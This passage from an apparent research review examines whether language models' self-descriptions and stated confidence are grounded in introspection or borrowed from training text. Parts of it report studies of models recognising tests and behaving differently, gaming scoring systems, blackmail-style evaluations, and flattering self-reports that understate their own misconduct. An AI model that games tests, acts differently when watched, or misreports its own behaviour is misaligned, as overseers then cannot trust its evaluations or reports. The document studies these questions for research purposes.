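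Tice and colleagues' scenarios are easy to recognise as AI safety questions. A model might also identify them as such and give the answer they seem to call for. If so, the study measured what models predict will happen in stories about AI safety, which could differ from what they would do when nobody has set up a dilemma.

Baek and colleagues argue that part of the misbehaviour researchers find in larger models is performative misalignment, in which a model acts badly to flatter researchers who seem to be looking for bad behaviour. They told several models that the users were real, then asked whether the conversation was real or a test. The models still called it a test 15% to 55% of the time. Passages in the style of an AI researcher, with technical terms and citations, raised the figure by 13 to 27 percentage points compared with plain writing.

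They also looked inside an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, as it processed replies in which a model faked good behaviour. When the prompt said that the developer was monitoring the conversation, features related to ratings ("How will this be rated?") were 75% more active, while features related to being caught were only 7% more active. The absolute differences were small, and Baek and colleagues conclude that current methods cannot distinguish flattery from scheming in these tests. The results therefore fall well short of showing that flattery is the cause.

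The idea applies less naturally to Tice and colleagues' base models, which were not trained to please anyone. Still, a base model will tend to continue a familiar kind of text in the familiar way. OpenAI raises a related worry that documents about alignment might make models better at spotting tests without making them behave better.

Questions about uncertainty have the same problem. A question such as "Are you well calibrated?" comes mainly from researchers and people who have read their work. A model could answer "I tend to be overconfident" because those people expect to hear it, without changing how it answers ordinary questions. Commentary would still have had an effect, but only on what the model says when asked about its confidence.

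### What carries over to uncertainty

Tice and colleagues recorded only which of two actions a model picked, not how it described itself in its own words. Three of their published examples involve uncertainty. In one, the model manages critical infrastructure, and its confidence in a decision has fallen low enough that it should defer to people. In another, an AI must judge the safety of a situation unlike anything in its training data. In the third, the model notices that it earns higher rewards by sounding confident "even when you're uncertain". All three come from the textbook, so none had matching documents, and Tice and colleagues did not report separate scores for them.

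Even separate scores would be weak evidence about calibration, because each of these prompts states that the model is uncertain, or why it should be, and includes a cautious option. A user who asks for an obscure mayor's birth year provides neither the hint nor the option.

The effects were also rather narrow. Tice and colleagues gave their base models a questionnaire on the five broad traits that psychologists use to describe personality, such as conscientiousness and openness, and found only minimal differences. Differences in manipulative and callous traits were somewhat clearer, but post-training removed most of them. If documents about AIs choosing safely in a crisis barely affect conscientiousness, they are unlikely to affect how sure a model sounds about a date, and changing that would probably require text about uncertainty.

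Post-training may also limit how much commentary affects stated confidence and abstention. The effects in Tice and colleagues' study lasted where the post-training data rarely covered the behaviour, but every example reply shows some degree of confidence. Presumably far fewer include the Assistant describing its own reliability, so commentary is more likely to have a lasting effect on self-description. This is an inference from experiments on a different subject.

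### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have varied what a training corpus says about AI and uncertainty and then measured the result. The closest is *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026), which trained models on text with the names of people, places and other entities anonymised, so that they would memorise fewer facts and rely more on the evidence they were given. These models were better calibrated than ordinary models, especially when that evidence was incomplete or misleading. Pretraining text can therefore affect how a model handles uncertainty, but here it did so by changing which facts the model learned, not by changing what the text said about AI.

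A direct test could be inexpensive. Tice and colleagues paid about $500 for roughly a billion tokens of synthetic documents, and adding half that many tokens after midtraining was enough to produce their largest effects in base models. Researchers could train one copy of a model on documents saying that AI systems bluff, and another on documents saying that AI systems admit ignorance. A third copy could get documents saying that human experts bluff, to check whether any effect comes from the descriptions of AI or just from more talk about overconfidence. All the documents would need to be equally confident in tone, or the models might just copy their style.

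The researchers would then measure calibration, abstention and self-description separately, before and after post-training that includes reinforcement learning. They should write some of the questions the way an ordinary user would, in case the models describe themselves more modestly when questions seem to come from researchers.

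## Whether a model's account of itself is about that model

Until someone runs that experiment, the evidence must come from existing models. Many of them produce statements that they sometimes sound too sure, and the hypothesis is that these statements come from text about AI in their training data. The fifth premise requires that no other cause explain the statements better. An obvious alternative is that the model can detect its own overconfidence and is reporting it.

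### A test for introspection

A model's description of itself can be true without coming from self-knowledge. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer-based language model because its developer trained it to. Lindsey therefore requires a report to be grounded, meaning that it depends causally on the state it describes. A grounded report would change if the model's state changed, even if its training text did not.

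"I am often overconfident" could pass or fail this test, whether or not it is true:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | The model is often wrong when it is sure, something inside it tracks this, and the report depends on that | The model detects real doubt behind its answers and takes this for overconfidence, although its stated confidence already allows for the doubt |
| Borrowed | The model repeats what it has learned about chatbots, and it happens to be overconfident | The model repeats the same description, but it is actually underconfident |

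A model can borrow a description of its own uncertainty from public commentary or from a developer's training examples. Measurements of its overconfidence can show whether the description is true, but not whether it is grounded in the model itself.

Lindsey adds that the model must not have worked out its state by reading its own earlier output. Any reader could look over a model's wrong answers and conclude, as the model might, that it is unreliable. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) uses a different definition, under which a fact is introspective only if a stronger model with the same training data could not report it. One of its examples is "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication". If the model's training included many corrections of its multiplication, another model could draw the same conclusion from them, so the statement is probably not introspective. By the same reasoning,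 a model that has learned from thousands of complaints about overconfident chatbots does not demonstrate introspection by agreeing with them.

### Asking about itself and about AI in general

It is hard to change only a model's calibration, but models already differ in how they behave. If their self-descriptions are grounded, each model's description should fit its own behaviour better than it fits other models' behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar tested this with nine evaluations, which covered demographic bias, factual knowledge, giving in to user pushback, gaming a scoring system, misusing tools, lying under pressure, breaking an airline's rules, handing customers over to a human agent, and extreme acts such as blackmail. They used six small and mid-sized models and three larger ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), with the larger ones each run both with and without reasoning,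 for a total of twelve model entries.

In the pushback evaluation, a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly and the user then insists that another option is right. Blandfort and Pawar measured how often each model gave up its correct answer in each academic subject. They also asked the model to predict this rate by estimating how many times out of 100 it would change its answer. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates across subjects, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. A model that makes the same prediction for every subject scores 0, as Llama 3.3 70B did by always predicting 0%.

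The table gives the average correlation across all the evaluations and models.

| What the question contained | Whose behaviour it asked about | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | The model itself | +0.04 |
| A description of the situation | Capable AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The exact test items | The model itself | +0.24 |
| The exact test items | Capable AI agents in general | +0.28 |
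| The exact test items | Other models, each asked about itself | +0.35 |

Seeing the test items helped, but asking a model about itself instead of asking generic questions did not. With the items shown, the difference between the self and generic questions was −0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.10 to +0.03). Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did, though this comparison somewhat favours the other models because averaging several sets of answers cancels some of their errors. Blandfort and Pawar also scored each model's answers separately against every model's behaviour. The answers matched the model's own behaviour (+0.27) only slightly better than other models' behaviour (+0.25).

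Perhaps the models are so alike that there is little individual behaviour to know about. To check, Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the reliable variation in a model's behaviour is specific to that model:

$$\text{specific share} = 1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2,$$

where $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and $c$ is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. With $r_{\text{pool}} = 0.6$ and $c = 0.9$ (invented figures), the share is 0.56. The real shares ran from about 0.04 for factual knowledge to about 0.97 for breaking the airline's rules. For some behaviours, then, there was a great deal for a model to know about itself, and its answers reflected very little of it.

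Factual knowledge is the evaluation closest to uncertainty, because each model had to predict its own accuracy in each subject. When models were shown the items, their predictions correlated with accuracy at +0.43 when they were asked about themselves and +0.40 when they were asked about AI in general. Models mostly do poorly in the same subjects, so a model that knows which subjects are hard for AI in general can already predict most of its own weak ones. Blandfort and Pawar also asked six models about one another by name. The other models all predicted Llama 3.3's strong and weak subjects better than Llama 3.3 did.

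None of the nine evaluations measured calibration or abstention. The study is otherwise unusually careful, since Blandfort and Pawar wrote down their main claims before scoring the final test data and reported the ones that failed. In one of those failures, the models' apparent special knowledge of their own factual accuracy shrank from an advantage of 0.17 in the earlier data to 0.03 in the final test. The larger models' bare self-reports were not clearly better than the smaller ones' (a difference of +0.02), although the interval, from −0.12 to +0.17, is consistent with a modest improvement.

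### Where the shared picture comes from

Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models share a theory of how AI assistants behave, "learned from text about AI assistants". Pretraining supplies that text, and they point out that neither pretraining nor preference training rewards a model for tracking its own tendencies. The self-reports do look shared. Among the smaller models, bare self-reports about factual knowledge had an average correlation of 0.38 with one another, but only 0.12 with the reporting model's own accuracy.

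This is very close to the weak version of the hypothesis. But Blandfort and Pawar did not vary the text that any model learned from, so they can show that the picture is shared but not where it came from. Developers train their assistants toward similar behaviour, sometimes on text from the same few chatbots, which could also make the self-reports agree.

Some of the agreement can be explained without a theory of AI, because a capable model that sees the test items can judge which ones are difficult or tempting. The bare description gives the model less information. With only that description, even the generic question reached just +0.16, so any theory of AI assistants that models have learned from text isn't very good.

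### The flattering shift

Asking a model about itself did change the level of its predictions. In the six evaluations where a high rate means misbehaviour, bare self-reports averaged 15 percentage points lower than answers to the same question about AI in general. With the test items shown, the gap was 9 points. For factual accuracy, where a high rate is good, bare self-reports were 7 points higher. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the final results, so it is less secure than the claims they fixed in advance.

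The shift complicates the hypothesis, because commentary that calls AIs unreliable should make models admit to more faults if they apply it to themselves. The most striking case is gaming a scoring system. Given only a description, models overestimated by 31 points how often AI agents in general would do it, but underestimated their own rate by 2. They seem to have learned, plausibly from commentary, that AIs cheat, but they mostly didn't apply this to themselves. That counts against the premise that the Assistant takes descriptions of AI as descriptions of itself. However, the models' more flattering estimates of themselves were also more accurate in this case.

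Part of the shift may come from how models interpret the question. When asked what "you" would do, a model may state a policy ("I would not") instead of estimating a frequency. In a follow-up with the six smaller models, 72% of the answers about the model itself were exactly zero, compared with 49% when Blandfort and Pawar changed only the subject of the final question to AI in general. Clearer descriptions of misconduct could make the denials stronger. One Gemini model predicted that it would game the scoring system 75% of the time, but predicted 0% once the description made clear that this meant picking a wrong answer for points.

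Overconfidence may be different, because admitting to it makes an assistant look modest, whereas admitting that it would blackmail someone makes it look dangerous. Training that favours a good impression could therefore lead a model to deny that it would ever blackmail anyone but say that it is often overconfident, even without any influence from commentary. Blandfort and Pawar did not test this. Researchers could start by asking models how often they are overconfident and how often AI assistants in general are. Trained modesty should mainly raise a model's estimate for itself, while commentary should raise its estimate for assistants in general at least as much as its estimate for itself.

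### Predicting the next answer

Other experiments do find self-knowledge, but of something narrower than a general tendency. Binder and colleagues finetuned models on 30,000 questions about their own hypothetical answers. In one example, the model has to give the second character of what it would write if asked to complete a sentence beginning "Near the summits of Mount". If it would have written "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The model had to answer without writing out its reasoning.

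Binder and colleagues then trained a second model on the same kind of facts about the first. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own answers correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's answers correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted its own answers more accurately than Llama did, by 49.4% to 36.6%. More training examples did not close the gap.

Another experiment came close to the causal test. Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training included no questions about how GPT-4o would answer. Its predictions about itself then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The predictions had changed with the behaviour, although no text had described the change.

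*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that a model may predict itself better than another model does because the two differ in their training data or built-in biases, rather than because it introspects. Lindsey summarises a related finding that models predict other models better the more similar they are, and every model is most similar to itself. The objection is good if introspection requires a special faculty. It matters less for the commentary hypothesis, because an answer that a model gets by running its usual computation doesn't come from text about AI.

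Finetuning may not be necessary. In *Me, Myself, and $\pi$*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict things such as a particular word in their next response, or what they would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it. Without special training, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021), though the objection about similarity applies here too.

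Binder and colleagues also found limits. They trained models to predict whether they would change an answer when the user asked "Are you sure?", a task closer to uncertainty than predicting the second letter of an answer such as "Fuji". Llama predicted itself correctly 74.5% of the time, but GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 76.5% of the time, so Llama had no advantage in predicting its own behavior. On tasks with long outputs, such as predicting the sentiment of a film review the model would write, self-prediction was no better than guessing the most common result.

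### Describing a trained habit

In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and others studied something closer to a general tendency. They trained models on examples of a habit without describing it, then asked the models about themselves. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated the three main settings with open models, which learned to prefer gambles to guaranteed payoffs, write insecure code, or steer a user into saying a secret word.

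After finetuning, the models could often describe what they had learned. When asked questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?", they gave answers that matched their training 85% of the time for insecure code, 100% for gambles, and 66% and 56% for the two secret words. In each case, finetuning had changed a single layer of the model in the simplest way the method allows.

This is the best evidence that a model's general description of itself need not be borrowed, because the description changed along with the tendency even though no text mentioned the tendency. But the tendency may not have caused the description. Bozoukov and colleagues reproduced nearly the whole effect with a constant shift in the activations, like the one Wang, Engels and colleagues had found for caution. Such a shift might make a model choose gambles and also make it answer "risk" when asked "Which do you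 prefer: risk or safety?", without that answer depending on any information about its own choices.

The directions for gambles and for insecure code were also nearly perpendicular, and adding one direction rarely led a model to report the other habit. Bozoukov and colleagues suggest that the models may be adopting separate "self-aware personas" for different contexts rather than developing a unified awareness of themselves.

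If this extends to confidence, a model trained to sound sure might well describe itself as sure. That description would not show whether its confidence was justified.

### Injected concepts

Lindsey applied the causal test more directly, by changing a model's internal state during a conversation. To represent a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations just before it responded to "Tell me about dust" and subtracted its average activations for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a thought into it, asked whether it detected one, and added the "dust" representation to its activations while it processed the question and answered.

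At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injected concept and named it about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, so it could not have inferred the concept from its own words. The injections did not make the model say yes more often to unrelated questions.

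Most attempts failed, some oddly. After Lindsey injected "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injected thoughts, 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injection.

In another experiment, Lindsey put an unrelated word such as "bread" into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally called it an accident. If Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations before that reply, the model often accepted the word as intended. The text was the same in both cases, so the difference in its answers must have come from the activations. The model also made up a reason for having thought of bread, so even a grounded report may come with an explanation that isn't grounded.

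Critics mostly accept that the reports depend on the injection but dispute what the models are detecting. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, reproduced the effect in large open models. The models could detect an anomaly but often could not identify it, and their guesses were common, concrete words such as "apple".

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model toward a concept and no one altered its activations directly. Four open models often reported injections in these trials too, even when told to distinguish injection from prompting. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models detect that their state is unusual, but not that someone has altered it. They could not test Lindsey's models, which performed best in the original experiments, because outside researchers cannot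 alter those models' activations.

But these abilities may be stronger than ordinary prompts reveal. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites a study in which light finetuning raised the detection rate for injections to as much as 95.5%, with no false alarms. Singh and colleagues reply that finetuning may give a model a new mechanism for the task instead of revealing one it already had.

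Detecting unusual activity is very different from knowing that one is overconfident. A report of such activity still passes the causal test in a limited way, because it depends on the model's state. Singh and colleagues emphasise the stricter requirement that the model represent something about that state. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever a number crossed a threshold, and its reports would be accurate and grounded without any self-monitoring. Lindsey's experiments offer only indirect evidence on whether models meet the stricter requirement, as Lindsey acknowledges.

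### When the question changes the state

Even if a report depends on an internal state, it may not describe the state the question was about. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight open models rate their happiness, interest, focus and impulsivity from 0 to 9 during conversations. They compared the ratings with probes, which measure the models' activations along directions that correspond to these traits.

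The ratings barely tracked probe readings taken before the question. Even in the cases with a clear positive association, these readings explained only 2.0% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 13.6% for readings taken after the question. Asking the question shifted the internal state considerably, as did asking about the length of the previous reply.

Pushing the activations along a trait's direction usually changed the rating, so the ratings were partly grounded in the activations. But the rating was most strongly associated with the trait it was supposed to measure in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and trait, so the ratings were not specific. Larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, did no better.

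Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, ran roughly the reverse of the causal test, keeping the task fixed and changing the text. Four frontier models tried to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt, and rated their strain from 1 to 7 at each step. They could use a tool whose description promised to return them to a neutral state, but which did nothing. After using it, they rated their strain 1.17 points lower on average, though the task was still impossible. A tool with a neutral description had a smaller effect. The description's promise of relief was enough to lower the ratings, even when Szeider made the tool's response more neutral.

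Szeider acknowledges that the description may have changed the models' internal states as well as their reports. The description was also in the prompt, whereas public commentary reaches a model through training. Still, the experiment shows that a model's account of its own condition can follow the expectations a text sets, even when the model's situation hasn't changed.

### Why a model can know its next word but not its habits

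Overconfidence can be detected only across many questions. While answering one question, a model may have internal information about how sure it is of the answer, but it can't observe whether the answer is right, and it ordinarily has no record of the conversations that contain the other questions. Even with perfect access to its present state, it therefore couldn't determine whether it is overconfident in general.

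Blandfort and Pawar propose a similar explanation for their results. A model's next word is already represented in the computation that produces it, so training can teach the model to report it. But how often the model behaves a certain way across many situations is only implicit in the weights, which determine its response to each situation, and no single computation represents it. They present this as a hypothesis and did not look inside the models to test it.

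Their finetuning results fit this well. When they trained Llama 3.3 70B to predict its own responses, following Binder and colleagues, its accuracy on new examples rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its self-reports and its behaviour across situations barely changed, from +0.18 to +0.19. For a Qwen model, accuracy rose from 34.2% to 70.2% and the correlation only from +0.13 to +0.20.

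A constant shift toward risk would also be present when someone asks the model about risk, which may be why the models could describe their preference for gambles. That preference is a tendency too, so these models look like a counterexample, but a model could not learn how often it is right from a shift of this kind.

A model could learn its general tendencies from a record of its past behaviour, but this would give it no special authority about itself. Blandfort and Pawar showed models their own measured rates in some situations and asked them to predict the rest. The models' predictions had an average correlation of +0.19 with their actual behaviour. When Claude Sonnet 4 was given the same records, its predictions of the models' behaviour had a correlation of +0.28.

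"I am often overconfident" is therefore more likely to be something a model has learned to say than something it has detected.

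## What a model's stated confidence is based on

A model has no record of how often it is overconfident, but while it answers a question it may well have some information about that particular answer. The statement "I am 90% sure" could therefore be better grounded than "I am often overconfident". But "I am 90% sure" could also be a habit of speech, learned from the many people who write that they are 90% or 95% sure of something.

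### Tracing a number back to training text

Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, looked for the source of such numbers in the training data. Their method, TracVC (for "Tracing Verbalized Confidence"), needs models with public training data, so they mainly used the OLMo family. It has four steps:

1. The model answers a question, and a second prompt asks for the probability, between 0.0 and 1.0, that the answer is correct.
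2. A search engine retrieves the ten training texts closest in wording to the question and answer (content texts) and the ten closest to the confidence prompt and the stated number (confidence texts).
3. The researchers compute a gradient for each text, which gives the adjustments to the model's parameters that would make the text more probable. They compare it with the gradient for the exchange that ends in the stated number.
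4. They pair every content text with every confidence text and count which of the two has the more similar gradient.

If training on a text would adjust the model in the same direction as training on the exchange, the text plausibly helped to produce the exchange. The estimated influence of a training text $d$ on an exchange $x$ is

$$\psi(d, x) = \frac{\nabla \ell(d) \cdot \nabla \ell(x)}{\|\nabla \ell(d)\|\,\|\nabla \ell(x)\|},$$

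where $\nabla \ell$ is the gradient. The value is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The final score is the number of pairs that the content text wins, divided by the number that the confidence text wins:

$$\mathrm{ccr} = \frac{\sum_i \sum_{t \in T_i,\, f \in F_i} \mathbf{1}[\psi(t, x_i) > \psi(f, x_i)]}{\sum_i \sum_{t \in T_i,\, f \in F_i} \mathbf{1}[\psi(t, x_i) < \psi(f, x_i)]}.$$

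Here $T_i$ and $F_i$ are the content and confidence texts for question $i$, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A ratio above 1 means the content texts had more influence.

Xia and colleagues found opposite results for two models of the same generation:

| Model | Pretraining texts | Post-training texts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
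| OLMo2-7B | 1.12 | 1.72 | 1.42 |
| OLMo-7B | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.16 |

A ratio of 0.78 means that content texts won about 44% of the pairs, and 1.42 means about 59%, so both models drew on both types of text. The smaller OLMo2 model's preference for content came mostly from post-training data. Xia and colleagues conclude that the larger model may have learned to sound confident without learning when it should be confident.

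That conclusion needs several qualifications. The influence is an estimate because nobody retrained the models without the texts, and Xia and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates sometimes predict the effect of retraining poorly. The search engine matches words, so it misses texts that make the same point in different words. The result also depends on the measure used. By average influence score, even OLMo2-13B leans toward the content texts.

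When Xia and colleagues left the stated number out of the exchange, the ratios barely changed (from 0.78 to 0.75 for OLMo2-13B, and from 1.42 to 1.41 for OLMo2-7B). They interpret this as a sign that the method is robust, but it could also mean that the gradients mostly reflect the question, the answer and the prompt, and reveal little about why the model said 0.9 rather than 0.6.

The main limitation for the commentary hypothesis is that a text about confidence need not be about AI. A statistics exercise that requires a probability between 0.0 and 1.0 would match the confidence prompt better than most complaints about chatbots would. Researchers could use TracVC to help test the hypothesis by adding a third set of texts, about AI systems and their mistakes, but Xia and colleagues did not do this.

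### Evidence that models partly know what they know

Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reported early evidence that models have an internal signal of whether their answers are correct. Larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format. Models could also estimate fairly well the probability that an answer they had proposed was true, and they did better when they first saw several of their own attempts at the question.

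In "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know", researchers also trained models to predict whether they knew the answer to a question, without proposing one. The models gave higher probabilities of knowing the answer when the prompt contained a relevant source or a useful hint. This ability partly carried over to new kinds of question, but the predictions were less well calibrated there. The paper came out four months before ChatGPT, so the models did not learn to make these predictions from complaints about ChatGPT's false confidence.

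A model's activations can contain information about whether its answer is correct that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tested Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, on 1,000 trivia questions. The model stated near-maximum confidence 97.7% of the time, and its stated confidence distinguished correct from incorrect answers barely better than chance (AUROC 0.554). A probe, a simple classifier that Cacioli trained on the model's activations, reached an AUROC of 0.837 on the same questions.

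A probe trained to detect a model's uncertainty may partly be detecting properties of the question. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, trained probes on five small Qwen models to predict, before the model answered, whether ten sampled answers would disagree. They compared each probe with a classifier that used only the words in the question. In nine of eleven cases involving factual recall, the probe did no better than the classifier at the earliest layer where the probe worked. A question's wording often suggests that the person it asks about is obscure, so someone could learn to doubt the answer without knowing anything about the model. But in later layers the best probe beat the classifier in all eleven cases, so the wording probably doesn't account for the whole signal.

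### Confidence that forms before anyone asks

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) examines when a model computes the confidence score it reports. The model might compute it only when asked, by looking back over the question and answer, or it might evaluate the answer while producing it and store the result.

The experiments mainly used Gemma 3 27B. The prompt contained a trivia question, Gemma's earlier answer, a line break and then a request for a confidence rating. A language model processes text in order, so any information about confidence in its activations at the line break cannot depend on the request that follows.

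Kumaran and colleagues found information about Gemma's confidence in its activations at the line break and showed that the model used it when stating its confidence. In one experiment, they took these activations from a question where Gemma's confidence was low and inserted them into a question where it was high. Its stated confidence fell, although the text of the question and answer had not changed. Swaps between two questions with similar confidence had no such effect, and neither did swaps at the token after the line break.

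They also blocked some parts of the model from accessing information in others. When the position that produces the rating could not access the question and answer directly, the rating changed about 10% of the time, no more than in a control condition. When it could not access the line break, the rating changed about 21% of the time. The line break is therefore one of several routes by which information reaches the rating, but the model doesn't seem to calculate its confidence afresh when asked. The main findings also held in a Qwen model and mostly held in a model that reasons at length.

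The swaps show that these ratings pass Lindsey's causal test. That is much stronger evidence of grounding than anyone has found for models' general self-descriptions.

It is less clear what the stored information represents. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's ratings, while its activations at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model makes a richer evaluation of the answer than token probabilities provide. That evaluation is not necessarily more accurate, since the stated ratings predicted correctness slightly less well (an AUROC of 0.71) than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens did (0.75).

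Kumaran studied models that could withdraw their answers, and removed the part of their stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted whether a model would later stand by its answer, but was barely better than chance at predicting whether the answer was right. If stated confidence partly measures how ready a model is to commit to an answer, then a model can report its internal state faithfully and still be overconfident.

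### Why the report can miss what the model knows

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* studied the same problem using directions in the models' activations. Miao and Ungar had three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer each question 50 times, and trained a probe to predict how often the model was right. The probe's predictions for a Qwen model had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy, even though the prompts never mentioned confidence.

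The near-right angle between the directions for accuracy and stated confidence changed when Miao and Ungar asked for confidence differently. When the model only rated its confidence, without solving the problem, the two directions were weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.26. When it rated its confidence and solved the problem in the same reply, they pointed in partly opposite directions, with a similarity as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar suspect that the model mistakes signs of effort for signs of success.

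They then read the probe's estimate for each question and adjusted the model's activations until its stated confidence matched the estimate. On mathematics problems, the calibration error fell from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points for Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen. Miao and Ungar conclude that the models have the information and fail to express it. This conclusion goes a little too far, because the researchers trained the probe on answers they had marked right or wrong, and a model has no such marks when it is asked for its confidence. The experiment shows that a trained probe can recover the information, but not that the model could have used it unaided.

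In the same study, confidence directions from base models also raised and lowered the stated confidence of the post-trained versions. So part of the mechanism for expressing confidence exists before post-training, and pretraining text must have shaped it. That text could include commentary about AI, but it must contain far more statements by people about their own certainty.

### How well stated confidence predicts correctness

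Recent models' stated confidence usually carries some information, and sometimes a lot. Three studies measured it in well-known models. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) used 99 trivia questions. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) used about 3,000 questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports three sets of results, and the table gives the range across them.

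| Model | Study | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | Meyer and colleagues | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Meyer and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| GPT-5.2 | Dai and Wang | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Dai and Wang | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | *Confidence Comes from Experience* | 0.67–0.85 | 0.03–0.08 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | *Confidence Comes from Experience* | 0.66–0.81 | 0.08–0.22 |

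The studies used different questions, so their figures can't be used to rank the models. The two highest figures are imprecise because each of those models made fewer than ten mistakes. Still, every value is well above chance.

A model's stated confidence can be a poor guide to its actual chance of being right. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated between 90% and 100% confidence in nearly all its answers. In one condition, its confidence in those answers averaged 98.5%, but only 83% of them were right. *ConfidenceBench* scored models by the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower scores are better. Someone guessing at random among four options and always saying "25%" would score 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that, although the best two scored 0.103.

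### How far wording moves the number

A model's stated confidence can change with the wording of the question, even when what the model knows stays the same. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked for confidence again in two other ways, one of which asked for the probability that the answer was wrong. The stated confidence changed by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. Between 4% and 9% of answers crossed an 80% threshold, so a system that showed users only answers above the threshold would have shown or hidden those answers depending on the phrasing.

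The effect was far larger in the small Qwen models that Ghosh and colleagues tested. The researchers measured confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and as a choice between answering and passing when a wrong answer lost two points and a right one earned one. The pairwise correlations between the three measures were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25. Out of 15,000 numerical ratings, 13,121 were 90 or higher, and in 27% of those cases the model passed when it had the choice.

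*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found stated confidence more stable than Ghosh and colleagues did. On its robustness measure, where higher is better, stated confidence scored 0.913 on average when the confidence prompt varied and 0.986 when only the answer prompt varied. Models with up to 32 billion parameters were less robust, especially when they had to choose among verbal expressions instead of numbers. Model size and the change from numbers to words may therefore explain much of the disagreement.

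A model's stated confidence also depends on how the answer is worded. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang gave five open models answers to rate. The models' confidence was 11 percentage points higher when a correct answer was in its standard form than when it was in a less usual but equally correct one. Confidence differed by only about 6 points between a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. The standard form was also much closer to what the models would have written themselves, so their stated confidence may partly have reflected familiarity.

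The internal mechanism behind a model's stated confidence seems to vary less than the number it gives. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identified components in a small Qwen model that inflate stated confidence, then repeated the search with three rewordings of the confidence question. Six to eight of the ten most important components stayed the same.

### A real signal on a borrowed scale

Models' stated confidence numbers follow conventions that have little to do with the particular question. Dai and Wang found that each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its confidence ratings. GPT-5.2's most common rating was 95, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating was 100 on 68% of the questions. Gemini's answers with a rating of 100 were correct 79% of the time.

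To test whether the models' ratings followed the scale or only repeated familiar numbers, Dai and Wang replaced 0–100 with unusual ranges. On a scale from 3 to 38, where about one whole number in five is a multiple of five, GPT-5.2 still chose multiples of five 58% of the time. Gemini's ratings were clearly outside the range 18% of the time. Dai and Wang plausibly attribute this to how often certain numbers appear in pretraining text, but they did not trace it to that text. Web text is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because these models were presumably trained on much of the same web text and their most common ratings still differ. The most common rating was 90 for both Llama 4 models, 95 for the larger Qwen3 model and 100 for the smaller one.

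Suppose that a model has an internal signal $s$ and states a confidence of

$$c = g(s),$$

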